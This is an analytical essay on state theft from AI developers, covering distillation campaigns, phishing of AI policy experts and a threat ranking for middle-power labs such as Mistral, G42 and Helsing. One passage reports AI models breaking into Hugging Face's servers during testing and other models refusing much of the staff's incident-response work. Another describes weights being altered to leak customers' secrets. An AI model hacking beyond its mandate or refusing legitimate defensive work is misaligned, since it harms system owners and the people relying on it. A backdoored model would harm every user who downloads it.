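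The requests are much more specific than a five-year plan, but the military addressed them to Chinese companies, not to spies. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which would leave little time to steal a foreign system and adapt it. The military also had plenty of domestic suppliers. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 1,560 organisations that won at least one AI-related military contract in the same two years.

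Hardware is an exception, because some requests sought advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. The military could get language models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose models some requests named.

The requests suggest that foreign software for interpreting satellite images or underwater sound is a more attractive target than another chatbot. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task and had no access to classified ones, so it is unclear how much more attractive. The documents are also no longer online, so anyone repeating the study may have fewer to work from.

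### Six public cases

The table lists some of the best-known cases involving AI developers or the people around them. "State-directed" means a government agency or its contractor carried out the operation. "State-tolerated" means companies acted for their own benefit and the government probably knew. "Private" means there is no public evidence that a government ordered the operation or knew about it.

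| Began | Case | What they were after | State's role | Time since the July 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Apple engineer about to join the Chinese carmaker Xpeng | Self-driving car technology | Private | 9 months |
| May 2022 | Linwei Ding, Google engineer | Designs for AI chips and the data centres that use them | Private | 4 years 10 months |
| Early 2023 | Hacker in OpenAI's internal forum | Unknown; took details of staff discussions | Private, with no known link to China | About 5½ years |
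| May 2024 | Emails to American AI experts, including OpenAI staff | Probably unpublished information about generative AI | Probably state-directed | 6 years 10 months |
| Late 2024 | Distillation by six Chinese companies | The abilities of American models | State-tolerated, according to US agencies | More than 7 years |
| February 2026 | Hackers posing as an Anthropic employee | Accounts of AI policy experts | Probably state-directed | 8 years 7 months |

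Ding's case has the clearest link to a plan. According to US prosecutors, he showed slides citing national AI policies to employees of a company he had founded in China. He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, saying he wanted to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. The designs he took from Google related to high-end chips, an area in which the State Council had admitted in 2017 that China was weak.

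The jury convicted Ding of economic espionage. That offence does not require an order from a foreign government, only that the thief meant the theft to benefit one or knew that it would. The case partly supports Strider's forecast, although Ding approached the talent programme himself.

The American chip export ban of October 2022 can't have prompted his first thefts, because he began copying files five months earlier. It may have made the designs more valuable while he was still taking them, though.

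Emails sent in 2024 are the closest match to the usual prediction that hackers will target AI developers. In May, Proofpoint reported that someone had emailed fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The sender claimed to have a problem with an AI tool and asked the recipient to pass questions on to technical staff. An attachment contained malware that would have given the sender control of the computer. In October, OpenAI reported that the same group, which it suspected was based in China, had targeted its employees by posing as a ChatGPT user. OpenAI said its security systems had blocked the emails before they reached corporate inboxes.

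Proofpoint couldn't attribute the emails to a particular state with high confidence, and it inferred their purpose largely from who received them. It also noted a Reuters report of 8 May that the US government was considering limits on China's access to advanced AI software. As with Taiwan's chip industry in 2025, a threat to cut off supply explains the timing at least as well as a plan that was already three years old.

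### Copying without a break-in

The most extensively documented method in the table is distillation, training a model on another model's answers, which needs no break-in. In April 2026, White House science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios accused "mostly China-based actors" of this in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The article opens by calling them "China-backed", which is a stronger claim, because a company can be in China without the government supporting what it does.

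Five months later, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named the companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The report lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It accuses them of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did this through accounts and intermediaries, in breach of the American companies' terms of use.

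Even if the Chinese government knew about the distillation, that would not show that it ordered it. The agencies say that Chinese developers turned to distillation to close the gap with American models. China's AI plans have the same aim, but any company behind its competitors would want to catch up cheaply, with or without a government plan. The companies also kept trying when American developers blocked them. Persistence is one sign that a state has made a target a priority, but these attempts came from companies, so they don't show that the Chinese state had singled anyone out.

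The companies mostly used whichever models were among the best at the time. According to the advisory, Alibaba was collecting answers from GPT-5 in late 2025, and Z.AI was collecting them from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. A ranking of the latest models would have predicted these targets much better than any of the plans, which name no foreign developer.

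Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It says DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems make the advisory a poor source for exact dates, but they don't refute its main accusation. American developers presumably supplied much of the evidence, and they compete with the companies they accuse.

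A developer that had read the plans and spent its whole security budget on keeping intruders out of its network would have been unprepared for misuse of customer accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for unusual patterns in how these accounts are used and to share what they find with one another and with cloud providers. That work falls to the people who run a developer's commercial service as much as to its network security team.

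### The policy experts

Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes the newest case in the table, involving a hacking group that the firm calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. In February 2026 the group posed as a senior employee of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank rather than someone at the company. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the email asked for feedback on the military use of Claude.

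The same group sent the July invitations to help with a fictitious Senate report on AI export controls, posing as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. Mascellino (2026) explains in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* that the first messages were harmless. People who replied received a link to a fake login page that could take over their email account even if they used one-time codes. The hackers approached fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, according to Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026).

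That choice of targets suggested to Proofpoint that the group was interested in how the United States makes AI policy, not in stealing technology. The group had been writing to think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. Mascellino reports that Proofpoint sees the interest in AI as an extension of the group's earlier work on defence, energy and foreign policy. Someone relying on what the 15th plan says about AI would have expected the group to target engineers instead.

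This case also has the problem of attribution by motive. Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, servers and targets, according to Stan, so the targets are not fully independent evidence of what China wants. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

The labels in the table can be hard to apply, as with a similar campaign in 2025 in which hackers posed as a US congressman. Proofpoint attributes it to a group called TA415, which SecurityWeek describes as a private government contractor in Chengdu with ties to i-Soon. I-Soon sometimes hacked to order and sometimes in the hope of finding a buyer, so a contractor's involvement does not prove that an agency asked for the work. Proofpoint thought that many of TA415's targets fitted China's known intelligence priorities, but found the timing more striking because economic relations between the US and China were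 changing quickly.

### How long after the plans?

If AI's appearance in China's plans had led to a surge in theft, cases should have become common soon after 2017. Only the Apple case falls within four years of the 2017 plan, and it counts only if self-driving cars count as AI. Measuring from the May 2016 plan instead would add 14 months to every gap in the table. The gaps are shorter when measured from the 14th five-year plan, in March 2021. Ding began 14 months after that plan, the emails to AI experts came just over three years after it, and the distillation began more than three and a half years after it.

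None of these intervals is very informative, because AI has been in at least one Chinese plan continuously since 2016, so any later theft would have come after a plan that included it. They also vary too much to help a defender decide when to act.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 seems a better marker, since four of the six cases began after it. By then a few companies clearly had something that many others wanted, and anyone could try it. But six cases are too few to be sure. About 42 per cent of the time between the July 2017 plan and September 2026 came after ChatGPT's release. If the six cases had started at random times in that period, four or more would have started after the release about one time in five. Journalists and security firms also look harder for AI cases now than they did in 2018.

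It is too early to judge whether the 15th plan predicts targeting. TA419 sent its July emails four months after the plan was published, but the group had already used AI as a lure in February, before the plan was published.

### Developers outside the United States

All the AI developers in the table are American. SK Telecom, a South Korean telecoms company that now builds a national AI model, has also been broken into, but the break-in had no apparent connection with AI. In July 2025 investigators reported that intruders had taken SIM card data covering almost 27 million subscriptions, and that the first malware dated from 2021. They did not publicly name a culprit. The following month the government chose SK Telecom's team as one of five to develop a national AI model. Counting the case as an attack on a national AI developer would be technically correct but misleading, because the intruders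 arrived four years before the company took on that role and SIM card data is useful for fraud or for spying on people, but not for building a model.

Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and the Gulf states' laboratories aren't among the six cases, but that is weak evidence that nobody has tried to steal from them. Most of what is publicly known about such thefts comes from American prosecutors, agencies and security firms. The September advisory covers only the distillation of American companies' models, so it would not include a French or Korean victim even if the agencies knew of one. Others have little reason to secretly distil a developer's models if it publishes their weights.

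Companies can also keep break-ins quiet. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 about the hacker in its internal forum, but the public did not learn of the break-in until the New York Times reported it in July 2024. OpenAI's managers had reportedly seen no need to announce it because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual. A government-backed developer may have another reason to stay silent, since news of a theft would embarrass the ministry that funds the developer.

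Even cases that become public usually take years to do so. If someone had begun stealing from one of South Korea's five teams on the day the government chose them, and the case took the median 2.2 years in Kao and Tadepalli's collection to come out, it would become public in about October 2027.

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a foreign state has broken into its AI developer. Suppose also that one in five such break-ins becomes public within two years. Two years without news of a break-in should lower the estimate only to about 44 per cent.

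## When would a middle power's AI developer become a priority target?

A state has reason to steal from an AI developer if the value of what it lacks, multiplied by the chance of getting and using it, exceeds the expense, effort and risk of the intrusion, and if it has no easier or cheaper way to get the same thing.

Suppose a model would be worth $100 million to a Chinese company that had nothing like it. If spies have a one in five chance of getting the weights into use before they go out of date, an attempt is worth $20 million on average, so an operation that costs $5 million would be profitable. Now suppose the company can download a free model that is 90 per cent as useful. The stolen model would add only $10 million, the attempt would be worth $2 million on average, and the same operation would lose money.

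Hacking is getting cheaper, though. Otto (2026) writes in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that AI has removed state hackers' advantage in skill. Lee (2026) argues in the opinion article *Dark models* that AI also makes Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. If an attempt costs $1 million instead of $5 million, even the $10 million prize is worth trying for.

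Spies return to a priority target after failing, so cheaper hacking does not turn every developer into one. Suppose the first attempt has a 20% chance of success and each failure halves the chance for the next. At $1 million an attempt, the $10 million prize is worth one try, since a second would only break even, while the $100 million prize is worth five.

The arithmetic is more useful for ranking developers than for predicting a particular theft, because spy agencies don't follow it in practice. They have salaried staff and answer to politicians, and outsiders can't quantify their risks.

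### The cheaper routes

A state that wants a model can download one or have its companies distil one. By September 2026 Chinese companies had distilled versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that can collect answers from the best American models has little reason to steal a weaker French or Korean one.

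Know-how is harder to download, but a state can hire the people who have it or invest in their company. Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* calls recruitment an underrated part of China's effort, and describes foreign firms that handed over technology in the hope of access to the Chinese market. In January 2016 Chinese diplomats in Belgium recommended a partnership with Leuven Instruments, which supplies chipmaking equipment. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that eleven months later the company had a joint venture in Jiangsu with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Chinese side gained the company's cooperation as well as its documents, which is more than a hacker could have got from its network.

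### Mistral and its published models

Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known middle-power developer that publishes its weights and trails the leaders. It released a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the preview at 38, the best for any model from outside the United States and China. Open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher.

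Mistral kept training Large 4 and published the weights on 29 October. Mistral says that by then the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, had risen from 28 to 41 per cent, one point above Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Anthropic's closed model, Mythos 5.1, scored 60.9 per cent on the same test (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral also says that Large 4 leads open models in defensive security, but its own chart puts the model at 51 per cent, behind Xiaomi's at 56 and DeepSeek's at 57. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, calls it "Mid-Pack".

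No state needs to steal the weights of Mistral Large 4. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported at the time that Mistral was withholding them for about three weeks while developers, security specialists and governments tested the model. But Mistral had announced the publication date, so waiting was easier than breaking in.

The training methods and data are still secret. A gain of 13 percentage points in three weeks suggests that the methods have some value. Mistral also says that Large 4 uses 47 per cent fewer tokens per coding task than GLM-5.3, and China promises more efficient ways to run models in its 15th plan. A Chinese developer could use such a technique at once, because its models are so similar to Mistral's. But Artificial Analysis found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar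 ability. Chinese engineers might learn something about efficiency from Mistral, but Mistral doesn't have a clear lead.

An intruder might also want to change the model. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that someone could adjust a model to send secrets out of a customer's systems. Stock was warning companies about Chinese models, but an intruder who altered Mistral's weights just before publication could do the same to everyone who downloaded them. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this, and it would be hard to do unnoticed. Still, the possibility gives a state a reason to break into Mistral regardless of how good its model is.

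### Military work

A military contract can give a developer secrets that no published model contains. For example, a version of Mistral's Large 4 adapted to French command systems would presumably stay secret even though the original is public. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) describes Arcadia, a French programme for military command and control that involves Mistral and the defence companies Thales and Safran. In October 2026, Arcadia failed to win European funding, at least for now. La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026) reports that Airbus and Mistral extended their May agreement on aeronautics to cybersecurity in November.

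Helsing, the German drone company, is a clearer example of a developer with closed software and defence contracts. But it is an arms company, and no government has chosen it to build a general-purpose national model.

For Russia, Helsing is an obvious priority target while the war lasts. Russian troops may be able to extract some of the software from a crashed drone, but not the training data.

Arcadia resembles the command software that China's armed forces have requested from their many domestic suppliers. Combat data may be harder to get at home, because China has not fought a major war since 1979 and can't easily record drones hunting real vehicles. China can sometimes get military technology openly. In April 2019 its embassy in Israel recommended cooperation with the maker of the Aerostar drone, which the American, Dutch and Polish armed forces have used. The embassy noted that the manufacturer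 regarded China as its main market for development. A company that arms Ukraine is much less likely to seek Chinese business.

North Korea wants AI for attack drones, and its hackers have already stolen from South Korean drone makers. A South Korean developer with a drone contract has more reason to worry than Helsing, which supplies drones to Ukraine. North Korean hackers know South Korean networks well, and Pyongyang may be able to learn what it needs about Ukrainian drones from Russia, since North Korean soldiers have fought on Russia's side.

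### Other people's secrets

The most valuable thing a middle-power developer holds may belong to someone else. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls G42, an Abu Dhabi company, the United Arab Emirates' "national AI champion". G42 is leading construction of a huge data centre project with American partners. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster for OpenAI, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start up in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

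To run an OpenAI model in Abu Dhabi, the operators would normally need a copy of its weights on the servers there. OpenAI has not said publicly that any weights have arrived. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster, so G42's staff may never have access to the weights. But the Emirati side will be responsible for the building, the power supply and many of the people who enter.

G42's own models are a much less valuable target. In July 2026 the company joined an open-model alliance started by Nvidia, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

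China would have the strongest motive to steal OpenAI's weights, which its companies can't get through distillation. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, which ended China's open access to companies such as G42.

Whether China would try to steal OpenAI's models in Abu Dhabi depends on how well OpenAI protects its copies at home. OpenAI and Anthropic both lack enough protection against sophisticated state hackers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, cites a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research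 institute. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminals but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers. If that is right, thieves may not need to go to Abu Dhabi, because a host is the better target only if it is easier to steal from than the owner.

Iran has already threatened Stargate UAE. In April 2026, its armed forces issued a video with a map of where the site was supposedly under construction, a location that was not public at the time. Emirati officials now plan to spread much of the wider project across the country to protect it from missiles. That could make theft easier if the operators copy the model weights to every site. If each site independently had a 2 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft across five sites would be nearly 10 per cent.

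Russia and North Korea could also use stolen weights from models they could not easily train themselves. Mistral needed nearly 4,000 advanced chips for about two months to train Large 4. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about a terabyte, and one or two servers with eight high-end chips each could run it. OpenAI does not publish the size of its best models, but they too need far less hardware to run than to train.

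Both states would probably want such a model for hacking. In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. But stealing such a model might be unnecessary. When Hugging Face's staff tried to respond to the break-in, Anthropic's models refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai. North Korean hackers can download the same model, so OpenAI's weights would be worth stealing only if they were much better.

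Mistral may hold another company's secrets too. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, and the two agreed to explore using AI in ASML's products and engineering. China still buys most of its chipmaking equipment abroad and can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. If Mistral's engineers work with ASML's technical files, those files are probably a better reason for China to target Mistral than anything in Large 4. But ASML may keep the files on its own servers, since Mistral's customers can run its models themselves.

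Aksenov's case suggests that some people in Russia want ASML's files too. North Korea has so far targeted South Korean makers of chip equipment, which are nearer and whose technology is probably closer to what North Korean factories could use.

The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each state is to treat the holder as a priority target. The ratings are based on the reasoning above and only a few known cases, so another analyst could reasonably move several by one step.

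| What the developer holds | China | North Korea | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights and secret training methods (Mistral) | Low: its own models are as good or better | Low: can download the weights | Low: can download the weights |
| Military models and combat data (Helsing; Mistral if Arcadia goes ahead) | Medium: lacks combat data | Medium: wants drones, but Russia may help | High during the war in Ukraine |
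| A leading American developer's weights (G42, once they arrive) | High, unless OpenAI is easier to rob | Medium: useful for hacking | Medium: useful for hacking |
| A chip-equipment maker's files (Mistral, if ASML shares them) | High: a large and lasting gap | Low: easier sources nearby | Medium: wants older technology |

### Why worry early?

China's interest in technology from America's allies is not new. According to Fedasiuk and colleagues, US allies hosted more than 70 per cent of the 642 projects in the Chinese diplomats' bulletins.

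That figure overstates the allies' share because it must include the United States. Russia had 112 of the projects and the United States had 77, together 29 per cent of the total. Other countries had only about 70 per cent, and some of them, such as Ireland and Austria, are not US allies. Without the American projects, the allies' share could be as low as 58 per cent. Still, Britain and Japan together had 119 projects, well above the number in the United States.

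The 41 per cent share for AI at government laboratories is weaker evidence than it seems, because it amounts to about 33 projects in six years. The Russian Academy of Sciences alone had 40 of the 642 projects, so up to half of the roughly 80 projects at government laboratories may have been Russian. The examples include underwater drones and navigation systems.

A better reason to worry early is that recruiting an engineer can take years, so an intelligence officer who waits until a developer has something valuable may be too late. A Russian intelligence officer in The Hague was already interested in AI in 2020. A state might therefore approach people at a promising laboratory well before the laboratory's models are worth stealing. This argument supports early checks on staff and their foreign contacts more than expensive protection for the weights of mediocre models.

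### Why most developers can wait

China's own models are the main reason to expect less theft. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) describes Mistral's Large 4 as close to the big Chinese models but not competitive with those of Anthropic or OpenAI. Most other middle-power developers are further behind than Mistral. Chinese engineers can already use Chinese models that are equally good, so those who want something better will look to the United States.

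A middle-power developer may still have good data in its country's language, or records from hospitals and ministries. Spies could want these too, but they would want them to learn about people or to sell the data, and they could often get the records more easily from the hospital or ministry.

The case against early concern is strong for model weights, but it doesn't apply to Helsing's combat data or ASML's files, which aren't publicly available for China to download. A government that considers only the quality of its national model will overlook the developers that theft would harm most.

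### Events that should raise the estimate

Several public events could turn a developer from an opportunistic target into a priority target.

| Event | Why theft becomes more worthwhile | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer takes a lead in a field that China's plan names | China gains something it lacks | Mistral roughly ties with Chinese open models in coding |
| It signs a military contract | It will hold data that nobody publishes | Arcadia has no European funding yet |
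| It stops publishing its weights | The free route disappears | Mistral still publishes its best model |
| Governments impose new export controls | Buying access becomes harder | US controls made Anthropic suspend two models for nearly three weeks in June |
| It takes custody of another developer's weights | The prize becomes the other developer's model | Stargate UAE was due to start up in 2026 |

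Taking custody of a leading model should raise the estimated risk of targeting most, because it can bring such a model to a site that previously held nothing of interest. Closing a model's weights matters only if the model is better than those anyone can download. If a developer that trails DeepSeek stops publishing its weights, thieves can still download DeepSeek's better models.

New export controls could affect the three states differently. American controls give China more reason to steal American models, including from foreign hosts. Chinese controls would matter more to Russia and North Korea, which can now use Chinese models for free. Stock suggested in October that China might impose such controls. If it did, middle-power models would become more attractive, although Russia and North Korea could still download Mistral's.

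A defender can time its preparations better from these events than from a five-year plan. The UAE and the United States announced their project in May 2025, at least seven months before the first servers were due to start. Foreign spies could read the same announcement, but a government had time to prepare before there was anything to steal.

### Observations that should lower it

The estimated likelihood that China will target a developer should fall if Chinese open models pull well ahead of the developer's best model, or if an investigation shows that intruders took customer records and ignored the training code. It should also fall at first if Chinese investors or diplomats contact the developer, because this suggests that an easier alternative to spying is still available. If the developer turns them down, that alternative is gone, and the developer should watch for tailored emails to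 its engineers.

A year without emails tailored to a developer's technical staff would be informative if staff were good at reporting them. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its developer is a priority target. In any year, a priority target has an 80 per cent chance of spotting at least one such email, while any other developer has a 40 per cent chance, because criminals send them too. The ministry should lower its estimate to about 13 per cent after a year in which the developer spots none, and raise it to about 46 per cent after a year in which it spots at least one. If the developer never asks its staff to report anything, a year without reports is very weak evidence.

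### Forecasts already in print

In April 2026, three weeks after China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, the American security vendor PolySwarm published one of the most detailed forecasts, *Capability Gaps as Targets*. It lists the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel, France and Germany as the countries most at risk of Chinese hacking aimed at AI. PolySwarm expects the hacking to shift over the next 12 to 24 months towards start-ups, universities and joint research, and towards the cloud and login services that many organisations share.

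The forecast is useful on methods. PolySwarm warns that attackers may steal engineers' passwords and break into dataset stores and the systems developers use to train and release models, all of which Mistral or Cohere could sensibly check. It also links France's risk to AI in business and industry, which fits the idea that Mistral's work with Airbus and ASML matters more than its model weights.

PolySwarm's forecast of targets is too broad to be proved wrong. Its lists for six sectors name 15 countries in total, and the United States is on every list. It gives no probabilities and names no AI developer. Chinese hackers will almost certainly try to break into an AI company in at least one of those six countries by April 2028, whatever the 15th plan contains. PolySwarm also sells threat intelligence, so it gains if many companies think they are at risk.

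PolySwarm's lists and the thief's choice argument lead to different predictions for two middle powers, the UAE and South Korea. PolySwarm lists the UAE only as a hub for data and telecoms, and South Korea only for chips and telecoms. If China targets the best model weights it can reach, Abu Dhabi should become one of its top AI targets once OpenAI's models are there. A well-documented Chinese attempt on Stargate UAE before any on a Canadian or French developer would support that reasoning, though a single case could easily be chance.

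The Strategist's forecast, published a few days earlier, named only sectors. Its phrase "AI-enabling infrastructure" more naturally describes data centres and chip suppliers than the people who design models. Read literally, the phrase makes G42 a higher-priority target than Mistral. But it would also cover every cloud company in Australia, whose government and infrastructure operators the forecast was meant to advise.

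### Protecting what a laboratory holds

A ministry can't tell from any of this which laboratory China will attack next year. It can find out what each laboratory holds, and rank the protections accordingly:

1. **Another developer's weights.** These need the strongest protection, including guards, checks on staff and limits on how fast data can leave. A terabyte takes about a day to copy at 100 megabits a second, but more than three months at one megabit. Text answers need little capacity, although a busy service would need a higher limit.
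2. **A partner's engineering files and military data.** The safest course is often not to hold them. ASML can run a model on its own servers, and an army can run one on a network with no connection to the internet.
3. **Unpublished training methods.** The developer should record who opens them and, unlike ASML in Aksenov's case, make sure that suspicious downloads set off an alarm.
4. **Weights due for publication.** Secrecy is worth little here, but the developer should restrict who can change the files and let users verify that they have the genuine version.

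Under this ranking, one company may need several levels of protection. Mistral could leave Large 4 on a public website, while a room where its engineers work on ASML's files might still need defences against the Chinese state. A ministry that protected the whole AI sector equally would spend too much on the model and too little on the room.

The ministry can also attach conditions to the events in the table. Before it awards a military contract or lets a developer host foreign weights, it can require independent testers to try to break into the developer's systems, and delay delivery until the developer has fixed what they found. If even OpenAI is no higher than level 3, few middle-power developers are likely to be ready when the contract is signed.
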